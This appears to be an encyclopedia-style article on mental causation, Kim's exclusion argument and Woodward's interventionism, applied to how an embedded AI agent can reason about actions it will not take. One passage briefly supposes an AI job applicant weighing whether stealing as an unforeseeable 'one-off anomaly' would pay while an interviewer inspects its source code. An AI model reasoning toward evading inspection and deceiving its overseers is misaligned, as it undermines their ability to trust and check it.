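# Mental causation and the counterfactuals of an AI agent that is part of the physical world

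## Why a physical agent has trouble asking "what if I did otherwise?"

Mental causation is the influence of beliefs, intentions and decisions on what a body does. Philosophers have long disputed how this influence is possible, and today they mostly dispute what a decision contributes if the physics of the brain suffices for every movement a person makes. Artificial intelligence researchers face a related problem when they design agents. To choose between options, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each one, although it will take only one. An *action counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given option, whether or not it will. When the agent is a machine that knows it is a physical object running a fixed program, it is unclear what such a statement means for the options it won't take, and how the machine could arrive at one.

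### Outside the world and inside it

Much of the theory of rational choice describes an agent that stands outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and changes it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can imagine the result of each possible action a and choose the one with the highest score f(a), written arg max f(a). The game doesn't contain Alexei, so he never has to think about himself. The best-known formal version of such a player is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist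 inside any of the environments it considers.

Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*: a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on, with no boundary in the world's laws separating her from the rest of it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The action Emmy takes is therefore one more fact about her environment, and she takes only one. She has no function into which she could feed the other actions to see their outcomes.

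Every actual robot is in Emmy's position. A chess program works just as well when built as if it were in Alexei's, and many other engineered systems work well enough on the same assumption. The assumption causes problems when the environment contains other things that copy, model or predict the agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical study from Google, make this case for systems in which several agents learn at once. Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) as separate from the world, an assumption they call decoupled agency. They instead describe agents that predict their own actions along with what they will observe. They add that current AI agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind chatbots, also jointly predict actions and observations. An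 agent of this kind has beliefs about what it is going to do, and those beliefs make it hard for the agent to ask what would happen if it did otherwise.

### The five-and-ten robot

A robot may take one of two bills on a table, a five or a ten, and its only goal is to get the larger amount. Its program is deterministic and runs on a chip. A camera supplies the number printed on each bill, a comparison writes the larger number into a register (a small storage cell in the processor), and the arm moves to the bill that matches the register. The robot has a copy of this program in memory and can reason about it. A second machine next to the robot may read the registers before the arm moves. The choice between the two bills is a standard problem in the field, and this version adds the chip and the second machine to make the physics explicit.

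The robot deduces from its program that it will take the ten dollars. When it then considers taking the five, the supposition contradicts what it knows, and there are several ways to repair the contradiction. One is to suppose that the register still holds "ten" but the arm goes astray, in which case the second machine has read "ten" and will turn out wrong. Another is to suppose that the program is different and favours the smaller number. Then the second machine has read "five", and every other robot with the same program also takes the five. A third is to suppose that a stray particle has flipped a bit in the register, in which case other parts of the chip may be broken too. The robot ends up with five dollars under every repair, as a bystander would expect, but the repairs differ over what the second machine has read and what state the robot is in. If anything valuable depends on those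 differences, the repairs can also differ over which option is better.

The usual tools do not choose between the repairs. Suppose the robot tries to work out the consequences of an act A by conditional probability, the standard measure of how likely B is given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the robot is certain that it will not take the five, then P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0, so P(B given A) is 0/0, which is undefined. Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because a plain logical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. "If the robot takes the five, it gets nothing" and "if the robot takes the five, it gets a million" are then both true. Demski and Garrabrant prove that a robot which searches for proofs about its own acts can end up taking the five for this sort of reason. LessWrong's *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this work began, describes an informal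 version of the mistake, in which the robot supposes that it takes the five, recalls that it always goes for more money, and concludes that five dollars must be more than ten.

Even if a robot's imperfect knowledge of its hardware keeps the probability of taking the five tiny but above zero, so that the division is possible, the result can still mislead the robot. The web version of Demski and Garrabrant's text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they did this work, gives a counterexample. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many bad consequences. It therefore expects the right path to go badly and keeps left. This expectation is well defined, but it has nothing to do with what lies along the right path.

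The problem looks easy to a bystander, MIRI suggests, because the bystander describes the table and the bills first and adds a robot afterwards. Someone who can imagine putting in a different robot has already divided the world into an agent and surroundings with a hole where the agent goes, and most of the difficulty lies in making that division. The robot has to make it from inside the world. People evidently manage something similar. Asked what would happen if they took the five, they may say something absurd ("I'd have to be blind!") and then take the ten anyway. MIRI does not expect intelligent machines to have much practical trouble from inferring their own actions. The example matters because even when everything about the situation is known and the task is only to pick the larger sum, there is no agreed account of what the comparison consists in.

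### The terms of the debate

Nelson Goodman described a version of the robot's difficulty in 1947. A *counterfactual* is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, usually one contrary to fact, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Goodman noticed that such sentences depend on background facts that nobody can list without going in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains the problem with the match. The sentence assumes oxygen, a dry match and not much wind. We cannot keep all the actual facts apart from the striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. If we keep only the facts that would still have held had the match been struck, we are using a counterfactual to explain a counterfactual. The robot has the same problem with the contents of the register, because it is unclear whether to keep them fixed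 when supposing a different action.

*Causal models* get round the circle by laying down in advance what depends on what. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

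With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done (also 3). An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and affects others only through it. Setting the flame to 1 is usually written do(Flame = 1). To compute its effects, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and keep every other equation the same. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3 because intervening on a variable doesn't change its causes.

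For the robot, this gives two clear answers. The robot gets five dollars under both do(Arm = five) and do(Register = five), but the second machine still reads "ten" under the first and reads "five" under the second. The equations don't determine which variable is the robot's choice.

Unlike the gas and the flame, the register and the voltages on the chip are not separate things. Philosophers say that a higher-level state *supervenes* on physical states if it cannot differ without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because the arrangement supervenes on the painting's physical detail. It will still sell for much less, since price doesn't depend only on that detail. Like the arrangement of colours,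 the register's value supervenes on physical detail, so the register cannot hold "five" instead of "ten" unless something physical in the chip is different. The physical state that realises a mental or computational state on a given occasion is its *physical base*.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws together entail that he goes. This does not mean that anyone could have predicted it, because no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that Ted would have gone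 whatever he wanted. Under determinism, his thirst is part of what causes him to go. In a wide class of physical theories, the present state and the laws also entail the past. Supposing that Ted stayed on the sofa then means supposing that the past was different or that a law failed.

The robot's program fixes only the robot's own output for each input, but it does so as a matter of logic, whether or not the universe is deterministic. The robot therefore has two separate reasons to think its act is settled, and answering one may not answer the other.

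### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have two main rules for ranking options, and the rules differ over how to read the word "if". *Evidential decision theory* ranks options by what one should expect on learning that one had taken them. *Causal decision theory* ranks them by what they would bring about. A coin of unknown bias is enough to show the difference: a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does nothing to make it so. Writing S for a possible state of the world and u for how good an outcome is, the two scores for an act A are

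- evidential: the sum over S of P(S | A) × u(A and S)
- causal: the sum over S of P(A > S) × u(A and S)

where A > S stands for the counterfactual "if A were done, S would obtain". Causal decision theory has other formulations, but this one, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, shows most directly where counterfactuals enter.

The rules usually agree. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

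| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars under the evidential rule, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars, so the agent should take one. The causal rule treats the contents of the opaque box as already fixed. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent should take both, whatever p is. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million would have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

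A Newcomb problem can be built from ordinary hardware when the chooser is a robot, because the second machine can probe the robot's registers before filling the opaque box. The predictor is fanciful only when the chooser is human. Neither the evidential nor the causal rule solves the robot's original problem, though. The evidential score contains P(S | A), which is 0/0 for an act the robot is sure it will not do. The causal score contains A > S, so it assumes the action counterfactual that the robot was trying to find.

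### Why look to the philosophy of mind?

Philosophers of mind have spent decades on a similar problem. A woman decides to turn on the light and her finger moves. The decision is psychological, but the physics of her brain is sufficient to cause the movement, and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is that this leaves nothing for the decision to cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the problem threatens any property that physically different systems can share, not just mental ones. "Holds the number ten" is such a property, since chips of quite different design can have it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, connects the two debates directly. On that account, whether an AI system chooses freely depends on whether it is best explained as an agent with alternatives to choose from and control over what it does, and a deterministic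 algorithm underneath does not rule this out. In both debates, a choice is described at one level while physics settles everything at another. If philosophers can explain how a decision makes a difference in spite of that, a designer might be able to reuse the answer. It may not carry over, though, because philosophers mostly want to know how a decision that somebody took could have caused what followed, while the robot needs to know what would follow from a decision it is not going to take.

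### Four tests for a usable action counterfactual

Checking requires a standard. The following four tests are this reference's own and come from no author in the literature. A definition of "what would happen if I did this" is usable by an embedded agent only if

1. it covers untaken options;
2. the agent can compute it from what it knows;
3. it gives no credit for what the choice does not affect;
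4. it says what else changes with the act.

A designer needs coverage because choosing requires comparing options. A robot that can value only the option it expects to take has nothing to compare that option with, so it will do whatever it predicts it will do. Coverage also requires a single answer for each option. Plain logic gives too many, because if the robot doesn't take the five, every statement of the form "if the robot takes the five, then X" is true.

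The designer needs an account of counterfactuals that the robot can compute, while many philosophers may be content to say what would make a counterfactual true. An account that appeals to the exact physical state of the whole world might be correct, but the robot could not compute it, because it does not know the exact state of even its own chip.

The rule about credit keeps an agent from giving up money just to get good news. Suppose a weak battery makes robots of this model misread bills, so that those that take the five mostly have weak batteries. Taking the ten is then a sign of a healthy battery, but it doesn't charge the battery. A robot that counted a healthy battery among the benefits of taking the ten would, in some other situation, give up money just for a sign that its battery was healthy.

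An agent can also go wrong by holding fixed something that varies with its choice. In MIRI's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing as a one-off anomaly might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it. Stealing as a normal habit is a bad idea, because the interviewer will see it in the code and hire somebody else. A definition of the counterfactual that changes only the applicant's physical act and holds the interviewer's opinion fixed can't distinguish the two cases. A designer therefore has to know, for each option, whether the program, the second machine's reading and the behaviour of any copies change with the act or stay fixed. Newcomb's problem shows how hard it is to combine this with the rule about credit. An evidential decision theorist lets the million vary with the choice,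 while a causal decision theorist holds it fixed, like the battery.

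## The argument that physics leaves the mind nothing to cause

Jaegwon Kim aimed the exclusion argument at *non-reductive physicalism*, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical with them. Many philosophers hold this view because it seems to let them accept a scientific picture of the brain and still say that the mind has effects. Kim argued that if the view were true, mental states would cause nothing. He did not accept that conclusion himself, and he expected readers to reject it too and so give up the claim that mental and physical states are distinct.

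Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, rebuild Kim's 2005 version line by line. Let M be a mental state and M* a later one, with physical bases P and P*. Leaving aside some smaller assumptions, the premises are:

- *Supervenience*: every mental state has a physical base, and whenever the base occurs, so does the mental state.
- *Distinctness*: mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
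- *Causal closure*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
- *The exclusion principle*: an event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, apart from true cases of double causation.
- *No systematic double causation*: the effects of mental states are not all like the death of a prisoner whom two members of a firing squad hit at once. (The usual term for double causation is "overdetermination".)

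The dispute is about which properties of a cause produce its effect. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows an example from Fred Dretske in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The pitch and loudness of the shriek break the glass, and the meaning of the words plays no part. Kim worries that mental properties, like the meaning of the words, make no causal contribution.

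### The two stages

Suppose that one mental event, M, causes another, M*, as when a pain in the ankle leads to an intention to fetch some ice. M* has a physical base, P*, which would have been enough to bring about M* whatever had happened beforehand. So we can explain why M* occurred by saying that M caused it or by saying that P* was present. Kim found these explanations in tension and thought the natural way to reconcile them was to say that M caused M* by causing P*. In the same way, a restorer can change how a painting looks only by changing the paint. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see the tension, and Block thinks a non-reductive physicalist need not feel it, but none of them disputes that M causes M* by causing P*.

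The first stage concludes that M can cause M* only by causing a physical event, P*. In the second stage, Kim argues that P already causes P*. P is sufficient for M, so if M is a cause of P*, then P seems to qualify as a cause of P* too. M and P are distinct, but they don't cause P* independently, as two bullets might cause one death. By the exclusion principle, only one of them can be the cause. Closure requires P* to have a physical cause, so that cause is P. M therefore does not cause P*, and so does not cause M* either. Kim also gave a shorter version, which derives a physical cause for P* directly from closure, without considering M's base.

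The same steps apply to the five-and-ten robot. Let M be the state in which the program has evaluated ten as better, and P the pattern of voltages that realises it. Let M* be the program's next state, in which it has issued the command to take the ten, and P* the pattern of voltages on the lines to the motor. The program can't get into M* unless some such voltages occur, so M has to bring about P*. But an engineer with the circuit diagram can work out P* from P without knowing that the chip is comparing anything. If the exclusion principle holds and M is not P, the program's rating of ten above five played no part in moving the arm.

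### Identifying the mental state with its physical base

Kim's own solution is to give up distinctness. If the evaluation is identical with the voltage pattern, there is only one cause. The standard objection is Hilary Putnam's 1967 argument that physically different systems can share a mental state, as chips with different voltages can share a program. If M were identical with the pattern on one chip, it would also have to be identical with the pattern on another, but the two patterns are not identical with each other.

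Kim and David Lewis replied that one word can cover several properties. On their view there is no pain in general, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on, and each of these can be identical with a physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pain then stops being a single natural kind. Similarly, two robots running the same program on different chips would no longer share the state of having evaluated ten as better, though a designer who wants to reason about copies of a program would want them to share it.

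One can also identify particular events while keeping their properties distinct. This robot's evaluating ten as better at noon may be the same event as this chip's having certain voltages at noon. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that Kim's stated premises lead to this conclusion rather than to the conclusion that minds cause nothing. For the latter, Kim needs a further premise, that one event cannot be an instance of two different properties. He had defended a view of this kind in 1976, but it fits badly with the exclusion principle. It would make Brutus's killing Caesar and Brutus's murdering Caesar two simultaneous events with many of the same effects, and nobody thinks those effects were caused twice over. Kim hinted that the argument could instead be restated in terms of properties. Even if there is only one event, one can ask whether it moved the arm in virtue of being an evaluation or in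 virtue of its voltages, and the same problem then arises for the two properties.

Many patterns of voltages could realise an evaluation in which the five came out ahead. Neither kind of identity gives the robot a reason to suppose one pattern rather than another when it considers that evaluation.

### Closure and double causation

Lynne Rudder Baker rejects closure because she thinks we have more reason to accept ordinary explanations, many of which mention beliefs and desires, than an abstract principle that would undermine them. Some philosophers of chemistry think that science counts against closure. Its defenders answer that physicists have never had to fill a gap in a physical explanation with a mental cause. Few people would deny closure for a chip, and denying it would not be enough to escape Kim's argument, since Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that the longer version works without it.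 Supervenience is as hard to deny for a chip, because hardly anyone believes that two chips could be physically identical, with the same surroundings and history, and yet run different programs.

The argument then depends on the exclusion principle, which Kim called "virtually an analytic truth". Árnadóttir and Crane disagree in *There is no Exclusion Problem*. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, reports that they appeal to J. L. Mackie's example of a house fire. A short circuit, the oxygen in the air and some flammable material nearby all caused the fire. None of them excludes the others, and this is not double causation, because the fire would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. A defender of Kim could reply that none of these causes is sufficient by itself, and his principle concerns sufficient causes. Raatikainen thinks this reply confuses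 causes with sufficient conditions. If 10,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts of radiation, about five of them will eventually die of cancer because of it. The radiation causes those deaths, though it is far from sufficient for them. Conversely, if Mrs Smith puts a spell on the cyanide in her husband's drink, the cursed cyanide is sufficient to kill him, but the curse is irrelevant.

Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, lets both causes be sufficient and asks what double causation requires. She argues that m and p doubly cause an effect e only if both of these are true, and not merely because their "if" parts are impossible:

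- (O1) if m had happened without p, e would still have happened;
- (O2) if p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

Real cases of double causation pass the test. *Overdetermination and Mental Causation* (2011) gives the example of two gunwomen who shoot the same victim. If either had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the victim.

For the robot, (O2) becomes "if the voltages had occurred without the evaluation, the arm would still have gone to the ten". Its truth depends on how much P includes. If P includes the wiring and everything else that makes those voltages an evaluation, then P cannot occur without M, and (O2) is only trivially true. If P is just the voltages in a few cells, it can occur without M, for instance on a chip with different wiring. There is no reason to expect the arm to go to the ten in that case, so (O2) is false. Bennett's own example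 is C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers use as a stand-in for the physical base of pain. They could fire in a petri dish without any pain, but then they wouldn't cause anyone to pull a hand off a stove.

A dualist can't use this reply. If only a breakable law connects brain states to pains, then in the nearest possibility without the pain, everything physical stays the same and the hand still moves. The reply therefore works only if the two states are tightly connected, as a program and its hardware are.

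Martin Jones suggested a counterexample to the test. Billy waits until he sees Suzy fire at the victim and only then fires, but he stands closer, so both bullets arrive together. Had Suzy not fired, Billy would have fired into the air. The death seems to be doubly caused, yet one of the two conditionals is false. Bennett answers that the relevant cause is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which would have killed the victim without Suzy's shot. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) raises a different objection, that a physicalist cannot establish that mental causes are sufficient for their physical effects, and proposes treating them as necessary instead. This would suit the robot's case, where the main question is what would have been different had the evaluation been different.

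Other philosophers use shared powers to explain why the causes don't compete. *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* (Bennett 2024) describes Jessica Wilson's view that a higher-level state and its base can both cause an effect because they literally have causal powers in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to Gus stepping on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both hurt her, but nobody thinks she has been hurt twice.

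### Biology and geology

The argument seems to rule out causation by hurricanes, hearts and earthquakes as much as by pain. Some philosophers conclude that it must contain a mistake. Others reply that the causal powers of biological or geological properties are open to question, and that someone still has to explain how such properties can be causes.

Block takes the objection further by arguing that if causes at one level exclude causes at the level above, then all causal power drains down to the lowest level of physics. Whether there is a lowest level is an open question, and if there isn't one, the exclusion principle implies that nothing ever causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing on these grounds that nobody can be sure that cancer causes death until physicists settle the matter. Block attributes the lawyer's obvious error to the exclusion principle.

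Kim answered by distinguishing levels from orders. Levels concern wholes and their parts. A ten-kilogram rock can tip a scale that none of its molecules could tip alone, so the rock and its molecules do not compete. Orders concern two properties of the same thing. A pill is "dormitive" in one sense if it has some property or other that causes sleep. This is a second-order property, and the chemical property that causes sleep belongs to the same pill. The competition Kim has in mind arises between orders, so it need not shift causal power from rocks to particles. Block points out that orders do not appear in the supervenience argument. And even if Kim's answer preserves the causal power of rocks, it doesn't preserve that of the robot's program. Having evaluated ten as better is, roughly, the second-order property of having some voltages or other that do a certain job, and those voltages are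 a property of the same chip.

### Production and difference-making

According to *Kim's dilemma*, an article in *Synthese*, Barry Loewer offered another response by advising non-reductive physicalists to accept the double causation that their view entails. If one cause guarantees another, it is no coincidence that they occur together, which answers the usual complaint that systematic double causation would be an intolerable coincidence. Kim replied that a mere pattern of dependence would not give people what they want from mental causation. In a 2007 passage that Raatikainen quotes, he wrote that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation."

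Causation can be understood in two ways. On the *production* view, a cause brings about its effect by passing something on to it, such as energy or momentum. On the *difference-making* (or *dependence*) view, the effect would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without the cause. Loewer argued that Kim's thinking relied on the production view, and Kim agreed.

The exclusion principle is far more plausible for production than for dependence. A movement takes a certain amount of energy, and if the physical process supplies all of it, nothing else can supply any. On Block's description of the idea, two causes that each do 100 per cent of the work do more work than there is to do. Dependence has no such limit, so a fire can depend on both a short circuit and oxygen, and the arm's movement can depend both on what the program evaluated as better and on the voltages.

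Production has difficulties of its own. A billiard cue passes momentum to the ball and leaves a dot of blue chalk on it. Only the momentum affects where the ball goes, and the natural way to show this is to ask what would have happened without the chalk, which is a question about dependence. Production also leaves out *double prevention*, where a cause works by removing something that was preventing the effect. In a resting muscle, for example, a protein covers the sites where the filaments would grip one another, and a nerve signal releases calcium, which uncovers them. The energy for the contraction was already in the muscle. *Kim's dilemma* appeals to double prevention to argue that mental causation is not production at all. The robot's arm works in a similar way. The voltages in the register supply hardly any of the energy that moves it, but they switch transistors that let current through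 from the battery. If only production counts as causation, the battery moves the arm and even P has little to do with it.

Bennett doubts that changing the notion of causation is enough to refute the argument. Two riflemen doubly cause a death whether or not one believes in causal force, so someone who thinks causation is only dependence still has to explain why M and P are not like the riflemen. She is right, and her own test provides the explanation. Kim maintained as late as 2014 that the argument succeeds on any of the main views of causation. Kroedel (2019) takes the opposite side in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing that dependence is sufficient for causation. If so, and if non-reductive physicalism is true, it is easy to show that mental states have physical effects.

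Choosing requires causation in the sense of difference-making. To compare taking the five with taking the ten, the robot needs information about what varies with its evaluation, and the source of the energy is irrelevant to that. Kim may still be right that people want to be the origin of their acts, as well as wanting those acts to depend on what they decide. But a machine can rank two options without being the origin of anything in this sense.

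But the difference-making view does not supply the robot's action counterfactuals, because saying that the evaluation made a difference already implies that the arm would have gone elsewhere if the evaluation had come out differently. James Woodward and Michael Baumgartner also disagree about how to suppose a change in M when P fixes M.

### The version aimed at free will

In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris says of having coffee rather than tea that events in his brain made the choice for him. Christian List and Peter Menzies see a form of Kim's argument behind remarks like this. An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out their reconstruction:

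1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical with them.
4. An effect with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, apart from double causation.
5. Therefore there are no free actions.

A variant replaces the second premise with the claim that every cause is sufficient for its effect. Suppose a decision is sufficient for an act. The decision's physical base never occurs without the decision, so the base is also sufficient for the act, and it excludes the decision as before. This variant doesn't assume that physics is complete, so gaps in physics would not refute it. List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle, which they think fails if causes are difference-makers.

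People commonly expect two things of free will, that the agent is the source of the act and that the agent could have done something else. The exclusion argument threatens only the first, while an action counterfactual is about the second. Suppose a designer accepts every premise and concludes that voltages move the arm and evaluations never do. The robot still has to find out which of the two bills in front of it is better to take. It can ask what would happen if the voltages were different instead of the evaluation, but it then has to decide which of the many other voltage patterns to suppose, and whether the second machine would have read them before the arm moved.

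## Can one intervene on a state that physics fixes?

Doctors test whether a drug causes recovery by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others and keeping the two groups otherwise as alike as they can. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on such experiments. According to his *interventionist* theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. This makes causes difference-makers, and several non-reductive physicalists adopted the theory as an answer to Kim. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that it even lets scientists test what a higher-level property causes. The theory should also suit the five-and-ten robot, because "what would happen if I took the five?" sounds like a question about the result of an intervention. But the voltages on the chip already fix the state one would have to intervene on.

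### Woodward's definition

Woodward defines causes relative to a set of variables V. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while one holds every other variable in V fixed. A chain of direct causes can also make X a cause of Y, and in that case one holds fixed only the variables that lie off the chain. Woodward's four conditions on an intervention I, which Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), quotes in full, come to this:

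1. I causes X.
2. I overrides the usual causes of X, so that X depends on I alone.
3. I affects Y only through X. It may act along the path I → X → Y, but not along a path such as I → Z → Y that avoids X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause Z that reaches Y without passing through X, so P(Z | I) = P(Z).

Tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug can meet all four conditions. The toss alone determines who takes it, whatever the patients prefer. Condition 3 would fail if patients got better just because they were given a pill, which is why the other group gets a dummy pill. Condition 4 would fail if younger patients were more likely to get the drug. An intervention need not be anyone's act, so a stray particle that flips a bit in the robot's register could be one.

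A definition that required only that Y would change *if* something intervened on X would be met automatically whenever no intervention was possible, just as an "if" statement in plain logic is true when its "if" part is false. Baumgartner points out that the first human step on the Moon would then count as a cause of Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module, because these are one event and nothing can intervene on an event with respect to itself. He therefore reads Woodward as saying that X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible.

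### Baumgartner's exclusion argument

As before, M is the robot's evaluation, P is its voltages, and P* is the later voltages on the lines to the motor. Baumgartner's argument runs as follows.

1. If M causes P*, there is a possible intervention I on M with respect to P*.
2. By condition 4, I must be independent of every cause of P* whose route to P* avoids M.
3. P causes P*.
4. P's route to P* avoids M. The two are distinct, and supervenience is not a causal relation, so M is not a step on the way from P to P*.
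5. I would therefore have to change M while staying independent of P.
6. M cannot change unless P changes, because M supervenes on P. Anything that changes M is correlated with P.
7. So nothing could be an intervention on M with respect to P*, and M does not cause P*.

The same reasoning applies to every other effect of P, which implies that M causes nothing. M also fails the requirement that other variables be held fixed, since nobody can change the evaluation while holding the voltages fixed. Leaving P out of the set V does not help, because condition 4 applies to every cause of P*, whether or not the model includes it.

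This argument relies on weaker premises than Kim's. It requires P to be a cause of P*, but not necessarily a sufficient one, and it has no premise against double causation. Baumgartner imagines a neuron that makes two others fire, either of which is enough to make a fourth fire. An experimenter can silence one of the middle two and vary the other, so on Woodward's theory both are causes of the fourth's firing, however regularly they fire together. M and P are different because no experimenter can separate them in this way.

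Taken literally, the result is very hard to accept. In Baumgartner's example, an investor named Shamus is reaching for the phone to call his banker. When someone tells him that a credit crunch has ruined the investment, his arm relaxes. Most people would say that this intervenes on his belief and shows that the belief was moving his arm. But telling him also changes his brain, which is another cause of the movement, so it fails condition 4. When a technician uses a probe to write "five" into the robot's register, that fails the condition in the same way.

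In 2008 Woodward suggested that when an intervention is impossible, the causal claim is "illegitimate or ill-defined" rather than false. This blocks the argument, but as Baumgartner says, it doesn't help anyone who thinks it is true that decisions move arms.

### Exempting the physical base

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what one should hold fixed. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013), sets out the amended definitions. The first two conditions on an intervention stay the same, and the others become:

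- 3*. Every path from I to Y goes through X or through something on which X supervenes, or to which X is related by definition.
- 4*. I is independent of every other cause of Y, except causes on a path through X or through a variable related to X in one of those ways.

One also no longer has to hold the physical bases of X and Y fixed when testing whether X causes Y. M now counts as causing P* if changing M *together with its base* changes P*. The technician's probe and the bad news about the credit crunch both count as interventions.

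Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, describes an intervention on a higher-level variable as also changing the lower-level state in some way consistent with the higher-level change. He denies that the lower-level state is a *confounder*, a separate influence that could distort the result. Woodward argued that scientists already work this way. A researcher who tests a drug does not try to vary its visible properties while keeping its chemistry the same, and no one would test the effects of total cholesterol while holding each kind of cholesterol fixed.

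Baumgartner doubts that these examples carry over to the mind. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, and medical researchers assume that a drug works because of its chemistry. Each case involves only one influence, so there is nothing to confound. Non-reductive physicalists deny that mental properties reduce to physical ones in this way, and some add that mental properties have causal powers of their own. If they do, M and P could be two influences, and an experiment that changes both can't show which was responsible. This is a fair objection to those philosophers, but it has much less force for the robot, since no chip designer thinks that an evaluation is a second influence alongside the voltages.

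### An experiment that nobody can run

Baumgartner's main rejoinder is that the amended theory cannot be used to find out whether M causes anything. One hypothesis about the chip is that M and P both affect the next physical state outside P, and another is that only P does. Only an experiment that changed M while holding P fixed could distinguish them, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Yet the amended theory always implies the first hypothesis, because it counts M as a cause whenever changing M and P together makes a difference.

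Woodward accepts that no experiment can distinguish the hypotheses and concludes that they describe the same causal facts. He has always held that hypotheses differ causally only if they differ in what one can manipulate. Baumgartner answers that the arrow from M is then just a convention for drawing diagrams, and that one could equally choose to draw as few arrows as possible, which would leave it out. In that case interventionism gives no evidence against the view that mental states cause nothing, as Shapiro and Sober had hoped it would.

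Baumgartner seems to be right about the evidence, but the robot can ignore the dispute. If two hypotheses make the same predictions about every possible intervention, they also make the same predictions about each of an agent's options, and the agent needs only those predictions to rank them.

### Is the exemption ad hoc?

An amendment designed to let mental states be causes may seem to have no other justification. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) complain that relaxing the condition on interventions solely to allow causation by higher-level states is "non-essential", which in effect means ad hoc.

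*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) gives an independent reason for it. Experimenters control for other causes so as not to mistake their effects for the effects of X. This makes sense only if the other causes can be varied separately from X. Weslake therefore allows two variables into the same causal model only if one could in principle set them independently, and he applies conditions 3 and 4 only to causes that could appear in a model together with I, X and Y. A patient's age could appear in such a model, so a drug trial still has to control for it. P could not appear in a model with M, so the conditions do not apply to it. This restriction is safer than ignoring everything outside one's chosen model, which Baumgartner had already shown would lead one to mistake correlations due to an omitted common cause for causation.

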